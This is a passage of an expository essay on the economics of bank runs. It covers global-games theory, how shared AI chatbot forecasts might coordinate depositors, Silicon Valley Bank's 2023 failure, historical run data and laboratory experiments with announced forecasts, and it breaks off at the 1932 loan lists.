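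Suppose every depositor at the same bank, with α = 20 and β = 100, asks the same AI model and gets the answer 0.4. If each depositor treats the answer as one more private opinion, with errors unrelated to what anyone else has heard, she only adjusts her own estimate, and the threshold is about 0.52. If everyone knows that the others got the same answer, the same forecast leads to a threshold of 0.77.

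One model giving similar answers to millions of people acts as a public signal only if users know or assume that others are getting the same answer. They might assume this because most people use the same few products, or learn it from screenshots or a news story reporting that a popular chatbot calls a bank unsafe. Such a story could be more dangerous than the answers, even if it contains nothing new about the bank. Users don't need to be certain about what others have seen. In what game theorists call "common p-belief", everyone believes something with probability at least p, believes with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. Users of a popular chatbot may well have this kind of belief, since they can think it likely that others asked the same question without having seen them do it.

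Shared errors matter even if no user thinks about the others. In the example they did little harm because depositors had good information of their own and gave the chatbot little weight. Suppose instead that their private signals are poor (β = 4, a typical error of 0.5), so they give the chatbot's answer five sixths of the weight. If each depositor received an independent answer of the same quality, the pessimistic and optimistic errors would largely cancel. About 31% would withdraw from a bank of strength 0.6, and it would survive. If they all receive the answer 0.4, about 79% withdraw and the bank fails, although each depositor believes she is acting on a private opinion. If they also knew that the answer was shared, α/√β would be 10, and both a run and no run would be possible.

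Few people know much about their bank's assets, so the second case may be closer to reality for ordinary depositors. However, a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next, people use different models, and many would never ask. All of this makes depositors less likely to share the same errors. The calculations show which facts matter, but they do not measure how dangerous any existing chatbot is.

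### The probability of a run

In the model so far, a depositor's gain from a correct withdrawal does not depend on how many others withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner apply the method to the Diamond–Dybvig bank, where it does. The bank's long-term investment either succeeds or pays nothing, and stronger fundamentals make success more likely. Each depositor receives a private signal of the fundamentals with a small error. The bank then has exactly one equilibrium, in which depositors who do not need cash run if their signal is below a threshold and stay if it is above.

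The existing proofs did not cover this bank, because they work only if the motive to withdraw keeps growing as more people withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner found a proof that needs this only while staying is still the better choice, but it also needs the private errors to be spread evenly over a fixed range.

With a single threshold, they can calculate the probability of a run, which Diamond and Dybvig could not. Suppose that 10% of depositors need their money early, that each £1 the bank invests is worth £1 if cashed early or either £3 or nothing if held until later, and that the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out risk aversion, which in the full model is why people want a bank at all.

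| Promise to those who withdraw early | Depositors run if the chance of success is below | Probability of a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £1.00 | 33% | 33% |
| £1.05 | 42% | 42% |
| £1.10 | 50% | 50% |

These probabilities are much higher than those for real banks, because the example makes terrible investments as common as excellent ones. But the example shows the general result that a run becomes more likely as a bank promises more to those who withdraw early. With a promise of £1.00, depositors run only when £1 now is worth more than the average payoff from waiting, so these runs do no damage. With a promise of £1.10, depositors would run if the chance of success were below 37%, even if they expected everyone else to stay. Between 37% and 50%, they run only because they expect others to run, and these runs destroy investments that were worth keeping.

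Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that banks are still worth having if their investments are usually worth holding to the end. The best amount to promise people who withdraw early is more than the £1 the assets would fetch then, but less than a bank would offer if it ignored the risk of runs.

Their result also means that historical data showing that weak banks fail more often cannot rule out panic. Runs in the range from 37% to 50% are panics, but they happen at weaker banks because weak fundamentals make each depositor expect the others to leave. Morris and Shin likewise conclude that we should expect a close correlation between weakness and failure even if self-fulfilling beliefs play an important part.

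The argument requires some state of the world so good that nobody would run. Goldstein and Pauzner suggest that an outside investor might buy a bank with excellent prospects and pay its debts. They admit this is less plausible when the whole financial system is short of cash, but they also describe ways to reach the same equilibrium without assuming that such a state exists.

### Prices, queues and time

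The condition on α/√β is exact, but nobody can look up α and β for a real bank. Morris and Shin (2007) list this among the criticisms of their own approach in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*: if economists do not know what the noisy signals are in real life, it is hard to argue about which are more precise.

The derivation also treats the precision of public information as fixed. In *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006), people trade a financial asset before they decide whether to attack. Better-informed traders respond more strongly to what they know, so everyone can learn more from the price. In the basic version of the model, doubling the precision of private information quadruples the precision of the price, which multiplies α/√β by about 2.8. More precise private information then brings multiple outcomes back, the reverse of the earlier result.

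They obtain a similar result when people see a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking, such as news coverage of withdrawals. In Argentina the press reported falling bank deposits and a weakening forward price for the peso throughout 2001, before the government devalued the currency and the banks suspended payments. However, if the asset's value is only loosely related to the fundamentals that matter for the attack, its price cannot become precise enough to sustain multiple outcomes, and only one remains as private errors shrink to nothing. The accuracy of an AI forecaster that relied on share prices or reports of withdrawals would likewise depend on what depositors and traders already knew and did.

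Depositors can also watch each other directly, as they did in Toyokawa. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) models a queue that forms before the bank opens, which people can join or leave after looking at it. In the simplest version, each person gets a private, imprecise view of the gap between the number queuing and the number the bank can withstand. Multiple outcomes return once the precision of this view exceeds 2π. Even a rough view is enough, since this threshold allows a typical error of up to 40% of all depositors. Good enough private information about the queue therefore has the opposite effect to private information about the bank's strength, which helps to produce a single outcome. An earlier version, *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019), suggests that banks traditionally built large lobbies to keep queues off the street.

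Finally, real runs take hours or days, and depositors learn as they unfold. In *Inertial Coordination Games*, Koh, Li and Uzui (2025) study what happens after an initial shock, such as a burst of withdrawals, if each day's withdrawals weaken the bank for the next day. The result depends on how fast depositors learn about the fundamentals. If the precision of their beliefs grows more slowly than the square of time, the shock eventually stops mattering and the fundamentals decide the outcome, as in the basic global game. One new independent signal a day is slow enough, because precision then grows in proportion to time. If precision grows faster than the square of time, the shock can cause a self-fulfilling run even at a bank that would otherwise have survived.

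Faster learning helps a panic because recovery from a shock depends on disagreement among depositors. Some think the bank is strong enough to stay with despite yesterday's withdrawals. When they stay, staying becomes safer for depositors who are slightly less confident, and so on. Fast learning brings everyone's estimates together before this process has gone far enough.

Koh and colleagues give the example of people who meet at random each day and share everything they know. Each meeting doubles the precision of their beliefs. An AI system that pooled what its users had learned about a bank and shared it with all of them could have the same effect, even if everything it shared was true.

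## Silicon Valley Bank 2023: panic or weakness?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served nearly half of the venture-backed technology and life-science companies in the United States. On 9 March 2023 its customers asked for a quarter of their deposits back, and the next morning the state of California closed it. Depositors learned about the bank and about one another within hours, as in the fast-learning panics that Koh and colleagues model. But the bank had lost nearly all of its capital on bonds before the run, so it is hard to say whether the panic or the losses destroyed it.

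### The run

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as its customers deposited money from investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the central bank's review, SVB put much of this money into government-backed mortgage bonds, mostly with ten years or more to run. Such bonds are very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5% between March and December 2022. SVB's accounts carried most of its bonds at cost, because it intended to hold them until they matured. According to a note in its annual report, their market value was about $15 billion lower, a difference almost as large as the bank's entire capital of $15.5 billion.

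Management had removed the bank's hedges against rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that the bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could raise cash in a crisis. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large American banks.

On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. The same day Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, said it would close. SVB's announcement was accurate, and uninsured depositors took it as a sign of distress. Founders and investors discussed the bank in private chats and emails, and several venture capital firms, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, advised their companies to take their money out. SVB's chief executive asked investors on a conference call to stay calm. The finance researchers Cookson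 and Schiller found that tweets using the bank's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. New York time on 9 March. Tweets using its name jumped about two and a half hours later, so investors were discussing the bank before the general public was.

On 9 March, customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, nearly three times the bank's capital, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion. Together, these requests came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, a larger bank, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days before it failed in 2008.

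SVB did not have the cash or the collateral to pay, and California's regulator closed it that morning. On Sunday 12 March regulators closed Signature Bank in New York, and the government guaranteed every deposit at both banks, insured or not. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to other banks against their bonds at face value.

The Federal Reserve's review (2023) says the run "appears to have been fueled by social media" and by SVB's close network of investors and technology firms. This is more an impression than a finding, because the preface states that the review does not examine events after 8 March.

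### Whether SVB was insolvent

At market prices, SVB had almost no capital left at the end of 2022. The losses after it failed are consistent with this, but they also include the cost of the run. The deposit insurer sold about $72 billion of SVB's loans and other assets to First Citizens Bank at a discount of $16.5 billion, and in May 2023 it estimated its own loss at $16.1 billion. Adding the $15.5 billion of capital that SVB lost gives a shortfall of about $32 billion relative to the bank's accounts. Roughly half of that matches the losses on bonds, and the other half matches the discount. The discount probably arose partly because some loans were worth less than their stated value and partly because the sale was rushed. By this rough calculation, an unhurried sale would have left the bank with capital so close to zero that it is unclear whether it would have been solvent.

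The market value of its bonds also leaves out the value of having loyal depositors. If depositors accept 1% interest when the market pays 4.5%, each $100 billion of deposits saves the bank $3.5 billion a year, before the cost of serving them. A little over four years of such savings would cover a $15 billion loss. A bank that needs these savings to cover its losses is solvent only as long as its depositors stay, so its fundamentals partly depend on what depositors believe.

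### What the tweets can show

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) measured each listed bank's exposure to Twitter, meaning how much users had discussed it before the run, and compared how far the banks' share prices fell during the run. Their sample was about 5.4 million tweets from the start of 2023 to 14 March, according to Fortune (2023). In the June 2023 draft, the third of banks with the most exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than the others. In the August 2025 revision, the extra loss for highly exposed banks was 4.3 points. Bond losses and uninsured deposits do not explain the gap. Highly exposed banks with these weaknesses also lost more deposits in the first quarter of 2023.

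The findings on tone also changed. The first draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), emphasised that share prices fell immediately after negative tweets. In the revision, attention makes a weak bank's losses worse, particularly when users retweet messages widely, but negative tone does not. Morris and Shin's theory of public signals would predict this. But people also retweet important news more, so attention may partly measure how bad the news was.

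Because the researchers measured exposure before the run, the run cannot have caused it. But Twitter users do not choose banks at random. A bank whose customers work in technology and know one another will attract more tweets, and its customers might also have left quickly after a few phone calls. Controlling for uninsured deposits does not remove that difference. The hour-by-hour results have a similar weakness, because one piece of news can cause both the tweets and the selling.

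The study's main outcome is also the share price, which reflects what investors thought depositors would do, and it compares banks with one another in the days around SVB's failure. It gives good reason to think that social media worsened the losses of exposed banks, but it cannot show whether SVB would have survived without Twitter, especially as many of the messages that mattered were private.

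### Who withdrew, and from which banks

In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, although only two failed. A few large depositors, mostly institutions, caused these runs, while small savers mostly left their money in place. The withdrawn money went to the largest banks or left the banking system.

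The 22 banks that had runs tended to have weak balance sheets, but many equally weak banks had no run. The 22 were disproportionately listed on the stock market. Cipriani and colleagues see this as evidence that depositors coordinated on public signals, and everyone can see a share price fall. But listed banks may also have more large corporate customers, the group that was leaving, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the share price.

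### Four thousand earlier runs

The case that weakness decides the outcome rests on a much longer record. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses the accounts of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, about 37,000 banks, of which more than 5,000 failed. Before they failed, these banks typically had growing losses, shrinking capital and increasingly expensive borrowing. Simple ratios from published accounts therefore predict failure well, even when the failure involved a run.

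*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), by the same three economists, includes banks that survived a run, which a study of failed banks leaves out. The economists searched 372 million old newspaper articles by keyword, used language models to discard irrelevant ones, and had three models classify each episode, settling disagreements by majority vote. The resulting dataset contains 3,984 runs between 1863 and 1934, of which 1,910 ended in failure and 2,074 did not. For national banks, it matches about 95% of the events on hand-compiled lists. Most of the 10,341 failures in the data involved no reported run.

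About a third of the runs hit national banks, whose financial accounts survive. Correia and colleagues used each of these banks' earlier accounts to estimate how likely it was to fail, and then estimated how much a run added to its chance of failing that year.

| Runs on national banks, 1863–1934 | Added chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| All runs | 38 points |
| Runs on the weakest tenth of banks | 59 points |
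| Runs on the strongest tenth | About 10 points |
| Runs while another bank in the city also had one | 30 points |
| Runs that newspapers blamed on a false story or a mix-up | 11 points |
| The same, for the strongest third of banks | About zero |

Banks' accounts were a much better guide to which banks would fail than to which would have a run. When a bank that had a run within the next year was compared with one that did not, the first looked weaker in its accounts 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. For failures, the figure was 87%. News about other banks helps to explain the runs that accounts could not predict. A run elsewhere in the same city raised a bank's chance of having one the next year by about 3.5 percentage points, from an average of about 0.4%. Depositors often could not tell which banks were in trouble and ran on good ones too.

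*What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), the New York Fed's summary of the study on Liberty Street Economics, overstates the result when it says the strongest banks "essentially never fail" after a run. Ten points is a large addition when the average bank's chance of failing in a year was below 1%. Correia and colleagues treat the ten points as an upper limit, because accounts can miss fraud and losses that a bank has not yet recognised. SVB's main regulatory capital ratio, for example, was 12%, better than the 10% average of its large peers, because the ratio ignored the fall in the value of its bonds.

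### False alarms in the newspapers

The closest test of a pure panic comes from 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. In 1910 a crowd gathered at a Los Angeles bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and others mistook the crowd for a bank run and started a real one. A bank in Minneapolis had a run after newspapers confused it with one of the same name in Memphis. Only about 11% of such runs led to failure, and the strongest third of banks showed no such risk.

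This is the best available evidence against the idea that a false rumour can easily destroy a sound bank, but 53 runs are not many. If about 18 of them hit strong banks and none of those banks failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%. As with the false-rumour runs in Japan and elsewhere, newspapers may have called a rumour false because the bank survived, which would make the failure rate look too low. But several newspapers also blamed a false rumour for the 1924 run on a bank in Clovis, New Mexico, which failed and whose depositors recovered only 29% of their money.

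Another problem is that the score counts a bank as weaker if it has few liquid assets or relies on expensive borrowing. Both can be signs of insolvency, but they also make a solvent bank easier to bring down, as in the example of the bank with 100 depositors. The finding that weak banks fail therefore partly reflects this fragility. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review by the same economists, counters that depositors of failed banks recovered so little that most of these banks were probably insolvent already. But a forced sale also lowers what depositors recover, and nobody knows by how much.

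### Whether the survivors had help

Defenders of the panic view can reply that strong banks survived because something stopped the run. In 28% of the runs without failure, the bank closed temporarily. Other banks borrowed from neighbouring banks, or their owners put in more money. In about one run in ten, newspapers mention the local clearinghouse, an association of banks that could inspect a member and lend to it. In the Diamond–Dybvig model a run always ends in failure, but the bank in that model can't get outside help.

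Correia and colleagues accept that these measures saved banks and include them in their explanation. An inspection reassures depositors only if the inspector finds a good bank, and neighbouring banks prefer to lend to a bank that can repay them. Fundamentals therefore determine which banks survive, because they determine which banks get help. This explanation is convincing for runs that lasted days or weeks, but SVB's customers asked for most of their money in two days, which left little time for an inspection or a share sale.

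The record after 1914 can support either side. About a third of runs on national banks ended in failure before the Federal Reserve opened, and well over half did in the years that followed. The Federal Reserve may have prevented runs on healthy banks, so that the remaining runs were mostly on banks that could not be saved, or it may have displaced the private arrangements that had saved banks before.

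The banks that survived runs in March 2023 borrowed from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, while the government was guaranteeing deposits at the two banks that had failed. Their survival therefore does not show that they would have withstood a run without this support. The two sides disagree most about sound banks that face a fast run without help, and neither body of evidence contains many such cases.

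### Runs as discipline

Some economists think the threat of a run is useful. Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn made this argument in *The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements* (1991). A banker may waste or steal depositors' money. Depositors who can withdraw at any time have a reason to watch him, and paying withdrawals in order of arrival rewards those who watch, because they reach the front of the queue. If they see trouble, they withdraw and force the bank to close before the banker can lose the rest of the money, and he behaves better because he knows they can do this.

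SVB fits the last part of this story. Its managers had taken a large and badly hedged risk, and the run ended it. But the discipline came too late to change their behaviour, because depositors stayed while the bank bought the bonds and removed its hedges. On 1 March 2023, 23 of the 24 analysts who covered SVB's shares rated them "buy" or "hold", and the rating agency Moody's had not changed the bank's rating since 2007. *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that takes the speed of the withdrawals as a sign that depositors were surprised. Depositors who had been watching closely would probably have left sooner and more gradually.

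Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been increasing their bets against SVB since April 2022, so some investors had noticed the problem. Depositors did not act on it until they also had reason to expect others to leave. Runs have also hit healthy banks in the past, and bankers have less reason to be careful if well-run banks are punished too. And since the government paid SVB's uninsured depositors in full, large depositors elsewhere have less reason to watch their banks.

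### A true warning and a false one

Suppose an AI system that many depositors use warns that a bank is in trouble, and the warning starts a run. Going by figures from 1863 to 1934, the bank would probably fail if it was among the weakest tenth and probably survive if it was among the strongest. If the system warned about equal numbers of weak and strong banks, about 85% of the banks that failed would be weak and 15% strong. A failure after a warning is therefore better evidence that the warning was right than the Diamond–Dybvig model alone suggests.

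A false warning about a sound bank would do limited but real damage. The banks that survived runs based on false stories lost deposits and loans worth about 5% of their assets. Their deposits came back within two years, but their lending was still lower after three. Total lending in the city did not fall measurably because the money moved to other local banks. Deposit insurance should make such a warning less harmful today, but uninsured customers can now leave much faster, so a bank has less time to prove it is sound.

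A true warning about a weak bank is more likely to end with the bank closing. The warning may only bring forward a failure that was coming anyway, and an early closure can spare depositors and the insurer further losses. But a true warning can still do a lot of harm. City-wide deposits and lending fell by more than 20% after runs on weak banks, although bad local conditions probably contributed to both the runs and the decline.

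SVB lies between these cases. In late February 2023, an AI system that relied on analysts' ratings would have called the bank sound. One that read the annual report could have told customers, correctly, that the bank's losses on its bonds nearly equalled its capital. On 9 March the same answer would still have been true, but it would have added to the run. A customer with uninsured money would have wanted to hear it at either time, but by 9 March each customer who withdrew money because of it left less cash for the rest.

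## Laboratory banks: what depositors do with an announced forecast

SVB's depositors learned about its losses and about one another's withdrawals within the same two days, so nobody can separate the two effects. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell everyone exactly what a bank is worth, keep that value fixed, and then announce a randomly chosen forecast of withdrawals. If depositors know all this and still follow the forecast, it can only have changed what they expect of one another. No historical case allows this test, because a real rumour might always contain some news about the bank.

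For *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) ran the test with 18 groups of ten people at Chapman University in California. Each person had one experimental dollar, worth 10 cents, in a bank and chose, without talking to the others, either to withdraw it or to wait. In the main version, the bank promised 1.54 to anyone who withdrew. It then doubled whatever was left and shared it among those who had waited. If the bank could not pay all the withdrawals in full, the people who withdrew split its money equally.

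| Withdrawals out of 10 | Each person who withdraws gets | Each person who waits gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – |

Everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and so is everyone withdrawing. Waiting and withdrawing pay the same when three of the ten depositors withdraw. In the bank with 100 depositors, the two choices paid the same at a similar share, when about 28 withdrew.

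Before each choice, every participant's screen showed either "The forecast is that 3 or more people will choose to withdraw" or the same sentence with "3 or less". The first works as a warning and the second as a reassurance. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the forecasts were random, that everyone saw the same one, and that the experimenter knew no better than they did how many would withdraw. In six unpaid practice rounds, the researchers set the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true. The group then played 50 paid rounds, in which each forecast had an 80% chance of repeating the one before.

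### When the forecast had power

Arifovic and Jiang made coordination easier or harder by changing the amount the bank promised to people who withdrew. They set the number in the forecast to match the balancing point each time. Six groups played at each level.

| Promise to those who withdraw | Share who must wait for waiting to pay | Average withdrawals after a reassurance | Average withdrawals after a warning | Groups that followed the forecast throughout |
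| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.11 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
| 1.54 | 70% | 3.3 | 8.4 | 4 of 6 |
| 1.82 | 90% | 8.1 | 8.8 | 0 of 6 |

Groups followed the forecast only at the bank that promised 1.54, although in theory they could have done so at any of these banks. When the promise was 1.11, waiting paid unless about eight people withdrew, and participants waited even after a forecast of "8 or more". When it was 1.82, a single withdrawal cancelled the gain from waiting, and most people withdrew even after a forecast of "1 or less". In both cases participants could guess what the others would do without the forecast, but at 1.54 they could not. When Arifovic, Jiang and Xu ran the same game earlier without forecasts, outcomes at this level of difficulty varied widely from group to group. Arifovic and Jiang conclude that people follow an empty announcement when they are very unsure what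 the others will do, and they kept that conclusion in the published version, *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (2019).

In the four groups that followed the forecast throughout, the bank ran out of money in 71% to 86% of the rounds with a warning and in at most 5% of the rounds with a reassurance, although the bank was the same in every round. The forecasts both started and ended runs. A group that followed them perfectly would have earned about 1.44 a round, compared with 2.00 if everybody always waited and 1.00 if everybody always withdrew.

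One of the other two groups followed the forecast until about round 20, and the other until about round 26. After that, both withdrew regardless of the forecast. By then they had seen two periods in which reassuring forecasts failed because too many people withdrew. Warnings come true more easily at this bank, because only three people have to act on a warning, while a reassurance needs at least seven. So a forecaster that nobody fully trusts can stop being able to calm people while its warnings keep coming true. In these two groups, 85% to 88% of choices matched the warnings, but only 29% to 40% matched the reassurances.

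Participants cannot have followed the forecast only because it was on their screens and they assumed they were meant to use it. Participants at the other two banks saw the same kind of screen and ignored the forecast.

### Crowds of eighty

Banks have more than ten depositors, so Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) also tested larger groups in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*. They linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and had 1,246 people play the same game, some in groups of 10 and others in groups of 78 to 90. They used the promise of 1.54 and a safer one of 1.33, at which depositors earn more by waiting as long as half the group waits. In some groups the forecast tended to repeat from one round to the next, as in the earlier experiment, and in others it was drawn afresh at random each round. They classified each group by what at least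 80% of its members did in the last ten rounds.

| Promise | Forecast | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78–90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.54 | Tends to repeat | 4 waited, 2 ran | 4 ran |
| 1.54 | Fresh draw each round | 3 ran, 2 followed the forecast, 1 waited | 4 ran |
| 1.33 | Tends to repeat | 6 waited | 4 waited |

The six groups of ten in the top row are the closest repeat of the 2014 experiment. None of them ended up following the forecast, compared with four of six in the earlier experiment. Chance could explain the difference, since a gap this large would appear about 6% of the time if groups in both experiments were equally likely to follow the forecast. The participants and the screens also differed. Whatever the reason for the gap, the 2014 result is less solid than it looks on its own.

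None of the large groups settled on following the forecast. One followed it through several changes, but then too few people went back to waiting after a new reassurance, and the group ran from then on. Forecasts can still do harm in large groups. At a promise of 1.54, all eight large groups ended in a permanent run that no reassurance stopped. At 1.33, no warning could start a lasting run, even among 80 people.

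Standard theory predicts no difference between groups of 10 and groups of 80. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that people find a crowd harder to predict, and that one person can hope to lead the others back to waiting in a group of 10 but not in a group of 80. In a questionnaire afterwards, 16% to 22% of people in the large groups at 1.54 said they had begun by withdrawing because it was safer. Hardly anyone in the small groups gave that answer.

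The first paid round may be a better guide to a real run than the last ten, because a real bank does not reopen 50 times and participants had not yet seen what the rest of their group would do. In the large groups at 1.54, 64% withdrew if the first forecast was a warning and 31% if it was a reassurance. At this bank the balancing point is 30%, and the money runs out at 65%. So a forecast that participants knew was random seems to have raised withdrawals from about the balancing point almost to the level at which the bank fails. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the groups had different forecast sequences and participants had just seen forecasts come true in the practice rounds. Still, the gap is large and also appeared in the groups of ten (68% against 23%).

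### What the announcement has to look like

A random event does not influence people just because they can all see it. In a 1993 experiment by Marimon, Spear and Sunder, the signal was a blinking square on the screen, which did not tell participants what to do. The researchers first made the square change in step with a real change in the market, and prices kept reacting to it after the real change had stopped. But according to Arifovic and colleagues, the participants never coordinated on the square for long.

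In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) set up a market with five buyers and five sellers in which either a high or a low price could be an equilibrium, and publicly announced a forecast of the price. They describe their results as the first direct evidence that people coordinate on a signal with no information in it. The forecast coordinated people only if everyone understood its words in the same way. Arifovic and Jiang took three requirements from this study: the announcement must have an obvious meaning, everybody must see it, and people must have had some practice in which it matched what happened. A forecast such as "many customers will withdraw this week" easily meets the first requirement.

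Duffy and Fisher also varied whether traders could see each other's bids and offers. Prices followed the announcement every time when traders submitted bids and offers without seeing anyone else's and a single price cleared them all, but only occasionally when traders could watch bids and offers arrive. This is probably because people who can watch each other have less need of a forecast. It suggests that a forecast about a bank has the most influence before withdrawals become visible, and that once depositors see or hear of a queue, they will go by that instead.

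### People and the global-game prediction

Participants in these experiments were told exactly how strong the bank was. According to the theory of global games, this is why more than one outcome was possible, and there would have been only one if each participant's information about the bank's strength had contained a small error of its own.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups with common information to groups with private information and found only small differences in behaviour. Both groups behaved much as the theory predicts for private information. Participants switched from one action to the other at a threshold, which moved in the predicted direction when the researchers changed the payoffs. The theory was wrong about the importance of common information. It allows several outcomes when everyone has the same information, but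 those groups were about as predictable as the others.

The thresholds also differed slightly from the global-game prediction. Groups with common information were more likely than predicted to choose the action that is best if everybody takes it, while groups with private information came closer to the prediction. The tendency to choose the jointly best action would protect a bank, where the best joint outcome is that everybody stays. It would make currency attacks more common, because the best joint outcome for speculators is a successful attack.

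The large groups of 2020 fit this pattern. At the bank that promised 1.33, Morris and Shin's rule of treating every share of withdrawals as equally likely gives an expected payoff of about 1.29 for withdrawing and 1.08 for waiting. The rule therefore predicts a run, but all ten groups waited. At 1.54 it also predicts a run, and all the large groups ran. People seem somewhat less likely to run than the theory predicts at a fairly safe bank, and about as likely as it predicts at a riskier one.

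This evidence is somewhat reassuring because it does not suggest that people's behaviour becomes erratic when they all learn the same facts about a bank from the same AI system. But Heinemann and colleagues varied what people knew about the fundamentals. A forecast of what other people will do is a different kind of message, and the results of Arifovic and Jiang are the better guide to its effects.

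### A run at another bank

News of a run elsewhere can work like a forecast, because it shows depositors what people in their position may do. Researchers cannot isolate this effect using historical records because, as three economists explain in a VoxEU column, one shock may hit two banks at once, and nobody recorded what depositors believed about each other.

In *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion* (2017), Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu tested this in a laboratory where each bank had two depositors. If both stayed, each earned 60 points at a strong bank or 50 at a weak one, with each point worth 10 cents. A depositor who withdrew alone got 40 points and left the other with nothing. If both withdrew, they got 20 each. Even the weak bank was solvent, so the only reason to withdraw was fear that the other depositor would.

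Some participants played first and knew whether their bank was strong or weak. The rest did not know this about their own bank, but they saw how many of the two depositors at another bank had withdrawn. Half of this second group knew that the other bank was the same kind as theirs, and half knew that it was unrelated. Slides by the same team, *Understanding contagious bank runs* (Trautmann, Brown and Vlahu, 2015), give the results.

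| What the depositor knew about the other bank | Withdrew after seeing a withdrawal there | Withdrew after seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind as her own | 52% | 13% |
| Unrelated to her own | 21% | 16% |

The run spread strongly between linked banks. Between unrelated banks, the difference was too small to tell from chance. With only 72 observations, though, a true difference of 20 points is still possible.

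Participants also rated how likely the other depositor was to withdraw and how likely their bank was to be strong. Among those with a linked bank, seeing a withdrawal raised the average rated likelihood that the other depositor would withdraw from 0.31 to 0.52, but lowered the rated likelihood that the bank was strong only from 0.60 to 0.50. Participants' ratings of the other depositor predicted whether they withdrew, and their ratings of the bank had no measurable effect of their own. This fits Morris and Shin's account of public news. The fear was also self-fulfilling, because withdrawing earned more on average if the other depositor's chance of withdrawing was above roughly 43%, and 52% of these participants withdrew.

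Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2012), in *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions*, found that runs can spread between unrelated banks too. Their 240 students played 30 rounds at banks with ten depositors, five of whom needed their money at once and five of whom could wait. When about five depositors withdrew at one bank, 34% of those who could wait at an unrelated bank withdrew early. When all ten withdrew, 71% did. After allowing for what depositors knew about their own bank's recent condition, the link remained but was less than half as strong as between connected banks. At unrelated banks, a rise in withdrawals at one bank raised withdrawals at the other, but a fall did not reliably lower them.

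The length of the experiments may explain the disagreement. Brown and colleagues' participants saw the other bank once. Over 30 rounds, participants who need to guess what the rest of their group will do can start using the other bank's number as a guide, just as Arifovic and Jiang's groups used the random forecast. Depositors may also copy one another without reasoning this way. In *Panic bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2018) found that people withdrew after seeing others do so, even when in theory they should not have.

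Depositors outside the laboratory rarely know for certain that two banks are unrelated, because they have no experimenter to tell them. This was true of customers of the small bank in Gujarat, which had lent almost nothing to the bank that failed in 2001.

### From cents to savings

In Arifovic and Jiang's game, a participant who waited while all the others ran lost 10 cents. Participants earned about $14, half of it for showing up. With their savings at risk, people might think harder and dismiss a random forecast, or they might withdraw at the first warning because the safe choice matters more to them. These experiments don't show which, because none of them compared small stakes with large ones. The participants were also not typical depositors. Chakravarty and colleagues recruited undergraduates, and the average age in the 2020 experiment was about 22. Most real depositors also have insurance,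 which removes much of the problem the participants faced.

The result at 1.54 is more striking because the forecaster had no reputation and participants were told explicitly that it had no knowledge. People have one more reason to follow a forecaster if they think it knows something about the bank. Arifovic and Jiang expect announcements with real information to have at least as strong an effect in uncertain times, though they did not test this. But their forecaster also had a perfect record from the practice rounds, which real forecasters lack. Bank failures are rare, so few people have seen a forecast of one come true, whether from an analyst or a chatbot.

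The laboratory forecast also appeared on every screen at the same moment, and the instructions told everyone so. The experiments do not show how much it would still influence depositors if each read it alone, as they would a chatbot's answer. An official announcement is much closer to the laboratory conditions.

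## Official disclosures: the 1932 loan lists, Northern Rock and stress tests

An official announcement about a bank is as public as the laboratory forecasts were, but it usually contains new information about the bank. In the United States in 1932 and in Britain in 2007, depositors withdrew money after learning, correctly, that their bank had obtained emergency help. In 2009 American regulators published detailed estimates of how much the largest banks could lose, and markets calmed.

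### The 1932 loan lists

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a US government agency, began lending to troubled banks in February 1932 and kept its borrowers' names secret. Federal deposit insurance did not exist yet, so depositors of a failed bank lost some or all of their money, as Butkiewicz explains in a history of the agency.

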